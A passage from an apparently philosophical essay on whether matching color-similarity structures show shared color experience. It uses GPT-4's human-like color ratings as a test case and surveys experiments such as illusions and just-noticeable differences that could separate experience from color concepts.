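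A match between two people's color structures is evidence that their color experiences are the same, but it can't rule out a hidden difference, one that leaves the similarities between colors unchanged. Suppose that before seeing any data, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the experiences are the same, a 15% chance that they differ in a way that would change the similarities, and a 5% chance that they differ in a hidden way. A perfect match eliminates the 15%, so the chance that the experiences are the same rises to 94% and the chance of a hidden difference rises to 6%. Sameness is still 16 times as likely as a hidden difference, as it was before the match.

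To change that ratio, she needs a different kind of evidence, such as similarities in how the two people's eyes and brains work. Lockhead and Huettel (1999), in *Isomorphisms and subjective colors*, present evidence for isomorphic experience but limit their claim to people "with similar physiologies". Similar causes usually have similar effects, so it would be surprising if two people with the same kinds of cones, similar brains and matching judgments had quite different experiences. It is still possible, and someone who thinks experience can vary independently of the brain will find this argument unconvincing.

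### The argument from language models

GPT-4 poses a problem for anyone who thinks that a match is sufficient. These three claims can't all be true:

1. If two sets of color judgments have matching structures, the experiences behind them are the same.
2. GPT-4's color judgments match those of typical people.
3. GPT-4 has no color experiences.

The second claim has good support, since 85 of the 93 colors matched. Kawakita and colleagues neither assert the third claim nor infer from the match that it is false. Someone could keep the first claim by accepting that GPT-4 sees colors, but the match is a reason to believe this only for someone who already accepts the first claim. Anyone who denies that GPT-4 sees colors has to reject or revise the first claim, and there are three main ways to do so.

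One response is that structure isn't sufficient for experience. Block's imagined nation supports this view, as does the earlier example of a program that stores the average human ratings, since hardly anyone would say the program sees red. On this view, the match between groups of people doesn't by itself show that they share experiences either.

However, the stored ratings show only that structure can't create experience where there isn't any, not that two conscious beings with the same structure could have different experiences. A structuralist can therefore replace the first claim with a weaker one: if two beings both have color experiences, and the relations among those experiences are the same, then the experiences are the same. GPT-4 isn't a counterexample to the weaker claim, because it may not have color experiences. We already assume that other people have them, so the claim would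 still apply to people. Structuralists would still need to defend it separately against Palmer's kind of hidden difference.

Another response is that the judgments measure something other than experience. GPT-4 produced human-like ratings from hex codes and whatever it had learned in training, so color experience isn't necessary to produce them. People might also rely on what they know about colors, in which case the match between groups would show only that English speakers have similar color concepts.

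This response makes a good case for caution, but GPT-4's success doesn't show that people produce their ratings in the same way. People's experiences could shape what they say and write about color, and a model trained on that language could reproduce the pattern without having the experiences. The color-atypical participants are evidence that vision matters to human ratings, because they had learned the same language as the typical participants but their judgments formed a different structure.

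There is also some evidence that language doesn't contain everything people know about color. Savchuk (2025), in *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue*, reports on an experiment that compared the colors that people and a language model trained only on text chose for things such as the number three, anger and the made-up word "gricker". Savchuk suggests that direct perception, and not language alone, may be key to reasoning about color. The questions were about associations, so the answers are only indirect evidence about similarity ratings.

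The remaining response adds a condition on how the structure arises. In *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, Paßler and Doerig (2024) argue that any structuralist account of consciousness has to include the computational context. On their view, this context determines what the dimensions of a space of neural activity are, and therefore what the experience is about. For example, activity in two networks could form the same circle, in one because it represents hues and in the other because it represents compass directions. A structural account that ignored how each network uses its circle would have to treat a hue and a compass direction as the same content.

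The same idea helps with Newman's problem. The painted pebbles have the structure of human color judgments only because someone chose a relation that gives them that structure. A condition on context could exclude the pebbles, and perhaps GPT-4, by requiring that the system itself produce and use the relations in the right way. Most typical viewers would probably satisfy this condition, since people's visual systems have much in common. A match between two of them would therefore be stronger evidence of shared experience than a match with GPT-4.

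If the only reason to add the condition is to avoid concluding that GPT-4 has experiences, it explains nothing. A structuralist has to say what the right context is before looking at the model, and then accept the result if some future system meets the condition. Lyre's spatial and temporal relations between parts of the brain are one candidate, but it isn't obvious why experience should depend on those relations.

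The weaker claim about beings who already have experiences is the easiest of the three responses to defend, because it keeps the structuralist idea and needs no theory of which systems are conscious. On this view, the human study can support the claim that two people's experiences are alike only if we assume, independently of the study, that both people have color experiences and that their ratings report them.

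### Do the ratings reflect experience or color concepts?

That last assumption can be tested. Typical groups matched about 47 colors, far more than the 11 expected from basic color terms, so their ratings reflected more than basic color names. Participants could still have used finer concepts, such as "slightly pinkish orange".

Kawakita and colleagues mention three other tasks for studying color experience: choosing the odd one out, naming colors and judging just-noticeable differences. Choosing the odd one out removes the rating scale but doesn't stop people from silently naming the colors. A naming task measures color concepts directly. Researchers could tabulate how often people give each pair of colors the same name, then check how much structure remains in the similarity ratings after accounting for shared names.

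Just-noticeable differences depend much less on concepts than similarity ratings do, because people are comparing two nearly identical colors, and any name that fits one usually fits the other. The number of just-noticeable steps between two colors can serve as a distance. If a red is 20 steps from an orange and 30 from a pink, the orange counts as closer. If these distances produce the same structure as the rated similarities, shared names are an unlikely explanation. A mismatch could come from concepts, or from small steps not adding up to the large differences that people report.

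Moriguchi and colleagues gave young children a similarity task that depended less on vocabulary, but a child can have a concept of red without being able to explain it.

Visual illusions can separate experience from knowledge more directly. Tsuchiya and Saigo discuss the checker shadow illusion, in which a cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. Two squares have the same brightness on the page, but one looks much darker. Knowing this doesn't weaken the illusion. A participant who rates the squares as very different is therefore reporting how they look, not what she knows about them.

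When Tsuchiya and Saigo painted the surrounding squares white, the two squares looked the same to Saigo. To Tsuchiya they looked much more alike than before, but he could still tell them apart. Both men knew the squares were identical, so that knowledge can't explain the difference between their reports. A similar experiment with colored squares could test whether people's ratings follow how the squares look when that conflicts with what they know about them.

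Flickering patterns can produce illusory colors, which let researchers study color experience separately from the stimulus that usually causes it. Lockhead and Huettel found that people perceived similar relations among these colors and among ordinary pigments. The relations therefore don't depend on the particular light that pigments reflect. But participants can name an illusory green as easily as a real one, so their color concepts could still explain the similarity.

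Tsuchiya and Saigo propose comparing color structures at the center and the edge of vision in the same person, which would control for concepts. She has the same color words and knowledge in both cases, so a different structure at the edge could not come from a different vocabulary. It could still come from noisier judgments, because people see less detail at the edge. The researchers would have to make the discs there larger to compensate.

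None of these tasks guarantees that a judgment depends on experience. A commentary on Palmer's article describes a patient known as HJA, who had worked in fine art and advised on color. After a brain lesion, he reported seeing only in shades of gray, but he could still match colors of equal brightness better than chance. He was much worse at judging whether his answers were right, even when they were. Some information about color was evidently guiding his choices without producing an experience of it. A just-noticeable-difference task might pick up such information too, so it would help to ask participants how confident they are in each answer, as well as which colors look different.
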